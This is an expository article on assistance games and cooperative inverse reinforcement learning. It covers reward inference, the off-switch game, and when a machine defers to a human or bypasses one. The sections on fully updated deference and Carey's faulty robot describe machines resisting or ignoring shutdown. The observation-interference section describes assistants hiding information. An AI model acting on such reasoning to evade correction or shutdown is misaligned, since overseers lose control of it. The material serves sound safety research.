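# Tractability assumptions in assistance games and reward inference

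## What an assistance game is and what it promises

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing the person's goal. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to learn this from the person's actions while helping. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use the model to study value alignment, the problem of making a machine's actions serve what people want. Writing the goal by hand tends to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook case in which a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

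Two cooks share a kitchen and want the same dinner, but only the first knows that it will be risotto. The helper knows only that it will be risotto or onion soup, and the first cook is too busy to explain. The helper can start the stock, which both dishes need, and watch. If the first cook reaches for the rice, the helper gets out the wide pan. The helper can also ask, and the first cook, aware of being watched, may put the rice on the counter earlier than the recipe requires to show which dish it is.

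### The formal game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described a "hidden-goal Markov decision process", in which a user picks one goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant sees every move but not the goal. An earlier conference paper of the same title, also by Fern and colleagues, included people with dementia among the intended users. Both papers treat the user as part of the environment, following a policy that the assistant has to learn or assume. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose actions with the machine in mind, which lets the model represent teaching. They named the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The term "assistance game" now covers both kinds of model.

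A CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴹ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with H for the human and M for the machine.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | what is on the stove and the counter |
| Aᴴ, Aᴹ | the actions open to the human and to the machine | reach for the rice, stir, ask |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the stock boils, or boils over |
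| Θ | the possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is true | risotto or soup |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ) | the reward that both receive | progress towards the right dinner |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior: starting probabilities of states and parameters, known to both | how often this cook makes each dish |
| γ | the discount, between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less | dinner at seven beats dinner at nine |

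The game starts with a draw from P₀. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both the person and the machine see the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. T then produces the next state. In some versions, the person moves first within each step so that the machine can respond at once. The pair tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy, πᴴ, can depend on θ; the machine's can depend only on what the machine has seen. What it has seen boils down to a belief, b(θ), a probability for each candidate θ. Bayes' rule updates that belief after each human action:

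b′(θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ) ÷ Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′) · b(θ′), with the sum running over every candidate θ′.

Suppose the helper starts at 50 per cent for each dish. It assumes that a cook making risotto would reach for the rice at this moment with probability 0.6, and a cook making soup with probability 0.05. The first cook reaches for the rice. Risotto now has weight 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and soup 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the helper's belief in risotto rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.325, about 92 per cent. If the cook had reached for an onion instead, and that was equally likely under both recipes, the belief would have stayed at 50 per cent. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.05 are the helper's model of the first cook, and everything the helper learns depends on that model. If the model is wrong, the belief will be wrong too, possibly with high confidence.

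A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. Fixing the person's policy removes the second player and leaves a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts step by step, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and part of the state is hidden. The full state is the pair (s, θ). The machine sees s but never θ, and treats the person's actions as random events with probabilities πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). The chance of moving from s to s′ after the machine does aᴹ is then Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴹ), summed over the person's possible actions. The action the person actually takes gives the machine evidence about θ. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained a building assistant for the video game Minecraft, calls this an assistance POMDP. Fern and colleagues describe it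 as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, with the assistant placed in one of them and unable to see which.

If the person's policy is not fixed either, the task is to find the best pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this too reduces to a single-agent POMDP, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the machine's belief. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reduced problem's action space is exponential in the size of the reward parameter space.

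### Inferring a reward first and acting on it afterwards

Reward inference, the estimation of what a person wants from their behaviour, is older than assistance games and usually has two stages. In its classic form, inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm watches someone perform a task, estimates the reward that the behaviour maximises, and passes the estimate to a second algorithm that optimises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using this method for alignment. First, a robot that copies the human's reward may try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by having it optimise reward for the human. The second flaw is more fundamental. The method assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from it, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it.

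Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, illustrated the difference on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached, and it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her, and then add the filling. A two-stage system cannot make that plan, because it finishes learning before it starts acting. Shah notes that such a system may still pass on a whole distribution over rewards, so it can represent uncertainty, but it cannot plan around what it expects to learn later.

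The same integration lets the machine judge which questions are worth asking. A household robot designed only to learn θ might ask where its owner would prefer to hide if aliens landed from Mars. The answer would give it information about the owner's reward function, but a robot that also predicts its own future actions can infer that it will probably never need that information. Shah adds that the two approaches coincide in a special case, an assistance game split into a communication phase and an action phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly find that inverse reinforcement learning is the machine's best response in such a two-phase game, provided that the person demonstrates as an expert working alone would.

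### Four safety claims

Advocates of the framework make four claims for it. All four are about machines that solve the game, at least approximately, with people whose behaviour the model describes correctly.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of much of this work, cares most about the promise that machines will defer to correction. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) told an audience of safety researchers that machines solving assistance games will defer to humans, change only the parts of the world they are sure people want changed, and accept being switched off. He thinks that "under certain assumptions" one can prove that people will be happy with the result. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) say the machine's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about the person's preferences and from the assumption that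 the person chooses effectively in line with them.

But uncertainty alone is not enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes and interprets each human move as if the person were working alone. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, neither of the person's two possible moves can stop it from completing that shape. The robot is unsure at the start and updates by Bayes' rule throughout, but it fails because of how it models the person.

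The boldest claim is that the machine converges on the right goal. The CIRL paper (Hadfield-Menell et al.) ends with a call for "machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but none of its three theorems establishes this. One obstacle is that, under Bayes' rule, a θ that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability whatever the person does, so the machine can find the true goal only if the designer included it among the candidates. A model that excludes the truth is misspecified. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that, in one setting, a robot whose preference model omits something the person cares about keeps taking suboptimal actions, with positive probability, indefinitely. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al.) gives the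 first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated form of the game, but it measures success by the value lost against the best joint policies in hindsight. A machine could do well on that measure and still be unsure of θ if the remaining candidates called for the same help.

Solvers of the game should also seek information and let themselves be taught, although neither behavior is written into the objective. A robot that takes a moment to ask a question may avoid ruining a dinner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a small example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

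If θ = 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if alone will infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's output. It is the better first move for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a person working alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5. The literature calls a person who acts this way "pedagogic" and a robot that interprets actions as intended to teach it "pragmatic". The best results require both, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is infeasible when one is human.

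The last claim is that the machine gains nothing by deceiving the person. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training chatbots, in which people judge a model's responses and the model is trained to produce responses they prefer. People can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses, so RLHF can reward deception. In an assistance game, the machine is scored on the true reward, whatever the person believes about it. Russell gives the example of a child who tidies a room by shoving everything under the bed. The child does well if a parent's glance decides the matter, but would gain nothing from this trick in an assistance game.

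The original CIRL game lets both players see the whole state, so the assistant can hide little from the person. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) drops that condition and finds that even a perfectly aligned assistant may have reason to hide information. It calls an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward while leaving the person better informed. An optimal assistant must sometimes interfere because it has private information and no better way to communicate it than through its choice of what to hide. It may also interfere to learn the preferences of someone who considers only immediate outcomes, though it no longer has this reason if the person can tell it what they want.

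Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy still forms calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. This defence is fair in theory, but few users of a real assistant know its policy, and they may find it hard to see how its behaviour differs from deception.

### Five simplifications and a test

Exact solutions are out of reach for all but small problems, so working systems simplify. Five simplifications recur.

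- Single reward estimates: the machine keeps one value of θ, or one learned reward function, in place of its whole belief.
- Linear rewards: the reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer lists in advance, with θ as the weights.
- Boltzmann-rational people: the person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so that β = 0 means random choice and a large β means near-perfect choice.
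- Short horizons: the machine looks only a few steps ahead, or plans as if all doubt about θ will vanish after the next step.
- Small finite sets: states, actions and goals are few enough for a computer to enumerate. The earlier assistance games that Laidlaw and colleagues review had around ten possible rewards or fewer.

The same two-step test works for all five simplifications. The first step is to remove the simplification and see whether any safety claim fails. If one does, that claim depended on an assumption made for convenience. The second step is to keep the simplification and see whether it makes any claim fail. If no claim fails in either step, the simplification only saves computation, and engineers can adopt or drop it based on how much it saves.

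The answer can differ from claim to claim. The Boltzmann rule allows for human error, so a machine that uses it can learn from imperfect behaviour. Emmons and colleagues show that the rule can also give the assistant a further incentive to interfere with what the person sees. If a noisy chooser makes more mistakes with all the information than with part of it, the assistant earns more of the true reward by suppressing the rest.

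## Single reward estimates and the machine's reason to defer

The least computationally demanding way to handle uncertainty about θ is to ignore it. A machine that keeps one value of θ, a point estimate, faces an ordinary decision problem with a known reward, because no part of the state remains hidden. It also avoids most of the computation that inference requires. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) note that full Bayesian inference over rewards can take a great deal of computation in complex environments. They study two less demanding substitutes, the most probable θ and the θ that best fits the evidence. The simplification matters most when the machine has to decide whether to consult a person before acting. The off-switch game isolates that decision and is small enough to work out by hand.

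### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot with one candidate action, whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it, so U plays the role of θ. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait, in which case the person either permits it, for U, or presses the off switch, for 0. Acting at once stands for every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.

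Write π(U) for the chance that the person permits an action of value U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] to the robot, where E is the average over its belief. A robot that does not wait takes the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person permits the action exactly when U is at least 0. If the robot waits, good actions go ahead and bad ones are blocked, so it cannot do better by deciding alone. By the paper's first theorem, Δ is therefore never negative with a rational person, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, so even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan does better by waiting.

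Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a stack of old papers. With probability 0.7 the papers are clutter, and throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.3 the stack contains a document the owner needs, and throwing it out is worth −20. The expected value of throwing out the stack is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a robot that cannot ask should do it. If the robot can ask a rational owner, the outcome is worth 10 when the papers are clutter and 0 otherwise, or 7 on average. The gain from asking, Δ, is 7 − 1 = 6.

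A robot that replaces this belief with its mean takes U to be 1 for certain. It expects a rational owner to say yes, so asking and acting are both worth 1, and Δ is 0. The theorem still holds, since waiting is no worse than acting, but the two options are tied, so the robot will act without asking if asking lowers utility at all. By contrast, the robot with the full belief would accept a loss of up to 6 to get the owner's answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that when sending messages lowers utility in a more general game, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

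Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their theorem to a result about the value of information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision if the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) finds two gaps in the analogy.

One is that the answer may mislead. Neth gives the example of an assistant, Rob, who thinks that an expensive hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice has a 0.9 chance of wanting the hotel, and it is worth 45 on average if she does. But if Rob sometimes mishears a yes as a no, or the reverse, asking is better only if he mishears fewer than about 1.2 per cent of answers.

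The other gap is that a machine may not value information at all. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so real machines approximate it, and Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which the machine does best to refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome can also prefer not to learn. Neth's argument weakens the guarantee more than it affects practice, because such situations may be rare, and a robot with a margin of 6 in favour of asking can make fairly large errors and still do better by asking.

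### People who make mistakes

People also press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the Boltzmann rule, which for two options becomes:

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βU))

The paper divides U by its β, so its β measures noise and equals 1/β in the convention used here. Mistakes are most common when U is near zero and little is at stake.

With β = 0.1, the owner of the papers lets the robot clear real clutter with probability 0.73 and lets it destroy the document with probability 0.12. Asking is worth 0.7 × 0.73 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.12 × 20, or about 4.4, so Δ is about 3.4 and the robot with the full belief still asks. The averaging robot is sure that U is 1 and expects the owner to say yes with probability 0.52. It values asking at 0.52 and acting at 1, so its Δ is about −0.48. It clears the stack without asking and destroys the document three times in ten.

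A corollary in the off-switch paper shows that if the robot's belief puts all its weight on one value of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. For a known U of 0 or more, Δ = −U(1 − π(U)); for a known U below 0, Δ = Uπ(U). The published paper swaps these two cases. Neither expression can be positive, because a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by consulting the person and may lose if the person errs. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

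For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two terms:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which permission becomes likelier as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, by pressing the switch when μ is positive or by permitting the action when μ is negative. The second term is what the robot would lose if these corrections were random, like lightning. The first term is what it gains because the person's choice depends on U. Under the Boltzmann rule the slope is βπ(1 − π), which gives:

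Δ = βσ² E[π(U)(1 − π(U))] − |μ| Pr(C)

With μ = 1 and β = 0.1, the robot asks when its standard deviation σ is above about 4.5 and otherwise acts alone. Using a point estimate amounts to setting σ to zero, which removes the only term that favours asking.

Designers cannot fix this by making σ arbitrarily large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate robots that overstate their own uncertainty and find that Δ rises while the value delivered to the person falls. That value peaks when the robot's variance equals that of the correct Bayesian belief. It falls more steeply for robots that choose among more actions, so oversight should require giving up more value as tasks become more complicated.

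Gaussian beliefs and Boltzmann errors are convenient rather than realistic, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without both. A person with only two options who makes a mistake has picked the worse one. They therefore represent a fallible person as a rational player who, with some probability, maximises the negative of the true utility. This turns the problem into a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance draws both U and the person's type. The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability p₊ that U is positive (p₋ is the remainder), the average values e₊ and e₋ of good and bad actions, and the chances r₊ and r₋ that the person judges each kind correctly. Waiting is worth:

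p₊r₊e₊ + p₋(1 − r₋)e₋

The theorem as printed has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof has the right term. Acting is better than waiting when the benefits the person would wrongly block outweigh the harms they would rightly block. For the stack of papers with β = 0.1, the blocked benefits are 1.9 and the blocked harms are 5.3, so the difference is again Δ = 3.4. If the owner instead misjudged clutter and documents equally often, the robot would keep asking until the error rate reached 46 per cent.

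The formula implicitly requires that the chance of error not depend on how much is at stake. A Boltzmann chooser errs mostly when little is at stake, so when good or bad actions vary in value, the five numbers understate the value of that person's answer. Benavoli and colleagues object that nobody really minimises their own utility. This hardly matters with two options, because minimising utility then just means choosing the wrong one. Their stronger objection is that the robot in this version learns nothing from the person's behaviour.

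Their own version restores the learning step. The person first sends the robot a set of choices between options. The robot fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate and a margin of error for every option, and then acts, defers or does nothing. They simulated 1,000 such games with 30 noisy choices in each. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. The theory guaranteed this result, because the simulated people were all noisy and a robot without uncertainty never defers to a noisy person. The comparison among the other robots is more useful to designers. Three methods of computing the belief, from a crude approximation to a computationally intensive sampling scheme, led to similar decisions. The crudest adds only an estimate of the spread around the most probable function, which was enough to restore deference. Ensembles of reward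 models are another way to approximate a belief with little computation.

All these robots started from a prior that matched the population of simulated people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the analysis, acknowledges that real applications are unlikely to meet this condition.

### When one estimate is enough

A machine that cannot learn anything more about its reward loses nothing by using a point estimate. It can average the candidate reward functions, optimise the average, and behave exactly as it would with the whole belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for two-phase CIRL games, in which the person demonstrates first and the robot then works alone. The robot's best policy in the second phase is the one that maximises reward for the mean θ (Theorem 2).

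The office-supplies game, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, illustrates this. Suppose this time that the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The robot sees two staples, and its uniform belief narrows to the range from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. Averaging over the whole belief gives the same values, because the reward is linear in θ. If the reward were not linear in θ, the robot would have to average the reward functions, because using the mean θ could give the wrong answer.

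Suppose the robot can ask for the exact θ before it starts production. After seeing two staples, it gains nothing by asking, because 90 staples is the best batch for every θ below 1/3. After seeing one of each, its belief is uniform from 1/3 to 2/3, with a mean of 1/2. A robot that cannot ask then makes 50 of each and earns 50. A robot that can ask makes 90 staples if θ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between, which earns 53.3 on average. A robot that has replaced its belief with the mean misses this gain of 3.3, because it takes θ to be 1/2 and expects the answer to be 1/2.

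A point estimate of the reward is safe if no new evidence can arrive before the machine acts, or if no such evidence could change its choice. Neither condition holds with an off switch, because the person decides whether to press it before the machine acts, and that decision can cancel the action.

### Three estimates from one belief

Three different quantities are called point estimates. The posterior mean is the average value under the belief. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable value under the belief. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value that makes the observed behaviour most probable, ignoring the prior.

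Different single estimates of the reward can disagree badly. Suppose the robot began 90 per cent sure that the papers were clutter, then saw the owner look at the stack in a way that is 3.9 times as likely if something in it matters. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the papers are clutter is now 0.7, and the probability that something matters is 0.3, as before. The mean reward for clearing the stack is +1, the most probable value is +10, and the maximum-likelihood value is −20. With the noisy owner, a robot that uses the mean or the most probable value clears the stack without asking, and one that uses maximum likelihood switches itself off, also without asking. Only a robot that keeps the full belief consults the owner.

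The most probable value is a poor guide when the less likely outcome is much worse. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, clearing the papers would be worth −2 on average. A robot using the mean would leave them alone, but one using the most probable value would still assume +10 and clear them.

Milli and colleagues compare the three estimates in a game where a person gives the robot an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. Because the rewards are linear in known features and the steps are independent, the best robot acts on the posterior mean. On average, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. The maximum-likelihood robot is the most obedient at the start. It follows the first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one, provided the designer limits the size of θ. A robot that uses the posterior mean or the most probable value may disobey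 the first order, because a strong prior can outweigh it.

A second advantage of maximum likelihood in this setting is that the ranking of actions stays the same if the designer gets the person's β wrong, because the error only makes the estimate of θ too large or too small by a constant factor. The same error may change the behaviour of a robot that uses the posterior mean, since β determines how much weight the evidence has against the prior.

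A point estimate removes the robot's reason to defer in the off-switch game, but it can make the robot obedient in Milli and colleagues' game because orders there arrive whether or not the robot asks for them. The robot only has to interpret the orders, and never has to decide whether a person's opinion is worth waiting for.

### Fully updated deference

If a robot defers because it is uncertain about θ, it should defer less as it becomes more certain. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, obedience declines as the robot learns θ, until the robot follows only optimal orders. The table shows the same pattern in the stack-of-papers example, giving Δ as the robot becomes more confident that the papers are clutter.

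| Probability of clutter | Δ with a rational owner | Δ with a noisy owner (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −2.7 |

The robot's incentive to defer to a rational owner shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, but stays positive until it is completely certain. With the noisy owner, the robot stops asking once it is about 87 per cent certain.

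Critics base an objection called "fully updated deference" on this. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, presents it as a reply to Russell's group from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. According to the argument, the machine accepts shutdown because the person knows something about θ that it does not, but it can learn about θ by watching people. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and it optimises whatever its final belief recommends. A machine that foresees this also has a reason to resist shutdown now, since it could stay on, finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

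Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this last step. In their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, and they point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. In the example, asking the noisy owner is worth 4.4 and knowing the truth is worth 7, so the robot will bypass the owner if finding out the truth another way loses less than 2.6. Hiding the truth from the robot does not help either. If people's behaviour revealed nothing about θ, the robot would learn nothing about θ from a person's attempt to switch it off.

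*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that applies to the end state the objection describes. When one player's observations add nothing to what the other already knows, the better-informed player can decide alone without loss. A machine that knows everything the person knows therefore never needs to wait for the person, even if there are other facts that neither knows.

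They also show that a machine may bypass a rational person long before that point. In one example, a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the machine knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code earns 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running new code earns −5 and 5. If the machine always waits, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 only, and they average 1. If the machine runs old code at once and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. Bypassing the person helps here, even though the machine is uncertain and the person is rational, because the machine cannot pass on what it knows about the code. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the person more information makes the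 machine defer less.

Russell's side accepts that deference fades but denies that this is a defect. Russell is a co-author of both *Should Robots be Obedient?*, by Milli and colleagues, and the paper by Garber and colleagues. Milli and colleagues prove that in their game the best robot is blindly obedient only if the person is rational, so a perfectly obedient robot serves anyone else less well than the best robot would. A self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child knocks it into manual mode. A machine that had learned θ correctly would override people only when they were mistaken. It would also have good reason not to rush its learning, since waiting does little harm compared with an irreversible, large-scale error.

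This reply depends on the machine having truly learned θ, which it can do only if its prior includes the true value and its model of people is sound. The blog post describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about which colour people want, so no amount of evidence about colours will make it give up paperclips.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyses a less fanciful case, in which a robot may have a programming error. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. In 5 per cent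 of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. That loss is large enough to make the expected value of using the robot negative, whatever orders the person gives.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can reach an expected value of +0.9. The improvement disappears if the robot can avoid the states in which the button works. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified module rather than on the correctness of an entire prior and reward function. The theorems about deference assume that the robot's beliefs are correct, so they do not cover the faulty robot.

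Milli and colleagues also worry about bad models. They warn that the robot's "autonomy advantage" can turn into "rebellion regret", and they recommend that designers err on the side of obedience until models of people improve. They also propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order but checks whether it would have obeyed if its model had been fitted to that order alone. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying. The check catches some errors in the list of features, but not every kind of bug.

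The disagreement is therefore more about the purpose of an off switch than about mathematics. Russell's side treats the switch as a source of information for a machine that reasons well, while the critics want a safeguard against a machine that reasons badly, which uncertainty about θ does not provide. The objection is stronger for point estimates. A machine with a full belief stops deferring after it has gathered evidence, but a machine with a single estimate has no reason to defer to a fallible person from the first step.

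### Forced choices and incomplete preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that the person has one utility function and, at worst, chooses noisily. Benavoli and colleagues argue that some of this apparent noise comes from how researchers collect the data. People often care about several things that they cannot trade off at a fixed rate. Suppose a traveller scores a flight 8 for speed and 2 for its effect on the climate, and a train 3 and 7. The flight wins if speed has a weight above one half, and the train wins if the weight is below one half. If a questionnaire forces a traveller with no settled weight to choose, they may pick the flight on Monday and the train on Tuesday.

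A machine that assumes a single utility function will interpret the reversal as an error. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for a fully rational person with two utilities who draws a slightly different weight at each forced choice. The person's answers look noisy, especially where the two utilities conflict. By the earlier results, a robot with a point estimate will then never defer to this person, although the person has made no mistake. The researchers point out that the preference data used to train language models usually have the same flaw, because annotators must pick one of two answers and cannot call them incomparable.

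The proposed remedy is to let people say when they cannot compare two options. The robot then learns two or more utilities and treats one option as better only if it dominates the other, for instance by scoring higher on every utility. With these incomplete preferences, no other choice dominates deferring to a rational person, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem because it does not make deferring the best choice, and the robot may have no ranking where options conflict. The word "requires" in the paper's title is also stronger than what the proof shows. A robot with a full belief can defer to a person who only looks noisy, as it did to the owner of the papers. Incomplete preferences restore a guarantee for rational people with conflicting aims, and they stop the robot from mistaking that conflict for incompetence.

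The paper's third proposal does not rely on doubt. Suppose a machine receives a bonus, γ, for complying with a shutdown command, on top of the value of its tasks. It will comply as long as γ exceeds anything it could gain by staying on. Gains add up from task to task, so no finite γ is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite γ would make the differences between tasks irrelevant and the machine useless. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank outcomes lexicographically, so the machine compares them first on compliance and considers the tasks only to break ties.

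They concede that this works best for clear commands. A top-priority rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive at all, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. A shutdown order is simpler to interpret and check, which brings the proposal close to Carey's small verified module. But the model takes the human's command as given, so it does not cover a robot that avoids the states in which a command could reach it, as Carey's does.

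## Rewards linear in hand-chosen features

When a robot can learn nothing more, it can plan on the mean θ instead of its whole belief, but only if the reward is linear in θ. Most early work on reward inference assumes that it is. A designer lists features of a state that might matter to the person, such as a cup's height above a table, and the reward is their weighted sum:

R(s; θ) = φ(s)·θ = φ₁(s)θ₁ + φ₂(s)θ₂ + … + φₙ(s)θₙ

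The designer fixes the functions φ in advance, and the robot has to infer the weights θ.

### Matching feature counts

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the total reward. The value of a policy π is:

V(π; θ) = μ(π)·θ, where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's expected feature counts, which are the average totals of each feature under π, with later steps discounted. Two policies with equal counts have equal value for every θ.

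Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and its two features are the seconds it takes and the seconds it spends above a laptop. The straight route has counts (4, 2) and a detour has counts (6, 0). With reward weights θ = (−1, −3), the straight route has reward −10 and the detour −6. If the owner demonstrates the detour, the robot can infer that a second above the laptop is worse for her than a second of delay. It cannot tell how much worse, but it does not need to know this to match her reward, because any route with counts (6, 0) has the same reward as hers. If its counts differ from hers, its reward is lower by at most the length of θ times the distance between the two count vectors.

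Inference therefore reduces to matching feature counts. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm, assumes that people choose whole trajectories by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The gradient of the log-likelihood for each demonstration is then the observed counts minus the counts predicted by the current θ. The algorithm raises the weight of any feature that appears more than predicted, lowers the weight of any that appears less, and stops when the counts match.

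A grid of 100 squares has 100 unknown rewards if each square can have its own, but only three unknown weights if the rewards are linear in three features. Linearity also reduces computation, because once a program has computed a route's feature counts, it can score the route under a new θ with one multiplication per feature and no further planning.

### Teaching in a gridworld

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used feature matching in the CIRL paper to make teaching computable. A person who knows that a robot is learning has to solve a POMDP to find the best demonstration, which is hard beyond toy examples like the paperclips and staples. Linear rewards allow an approximation. The teacher works out φ_θ, the counts the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and picks the trajectory τ that maximises:

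φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward from the demonstration. The second penalises demonstrations whose counts would mislead the robot, and η sets the balance between them.

The experiment tested the rule on a grid with either 3 or 10 features. Each feature was highest at a centre known to both players and faded with distance. For the first half of the game, a simulated person steered from the middle of the map while the robot watched. For the second half, the robot started from a random state and acted alone, using maximum-entropy inference to estimate the reward. Each condition used 500 random reward vectors, with every weight between −1 and 1. For each vector, the study tried the simulated person both as an expert, who collected as much reward as possible, and as an instructive teacher, who followed the rule above.

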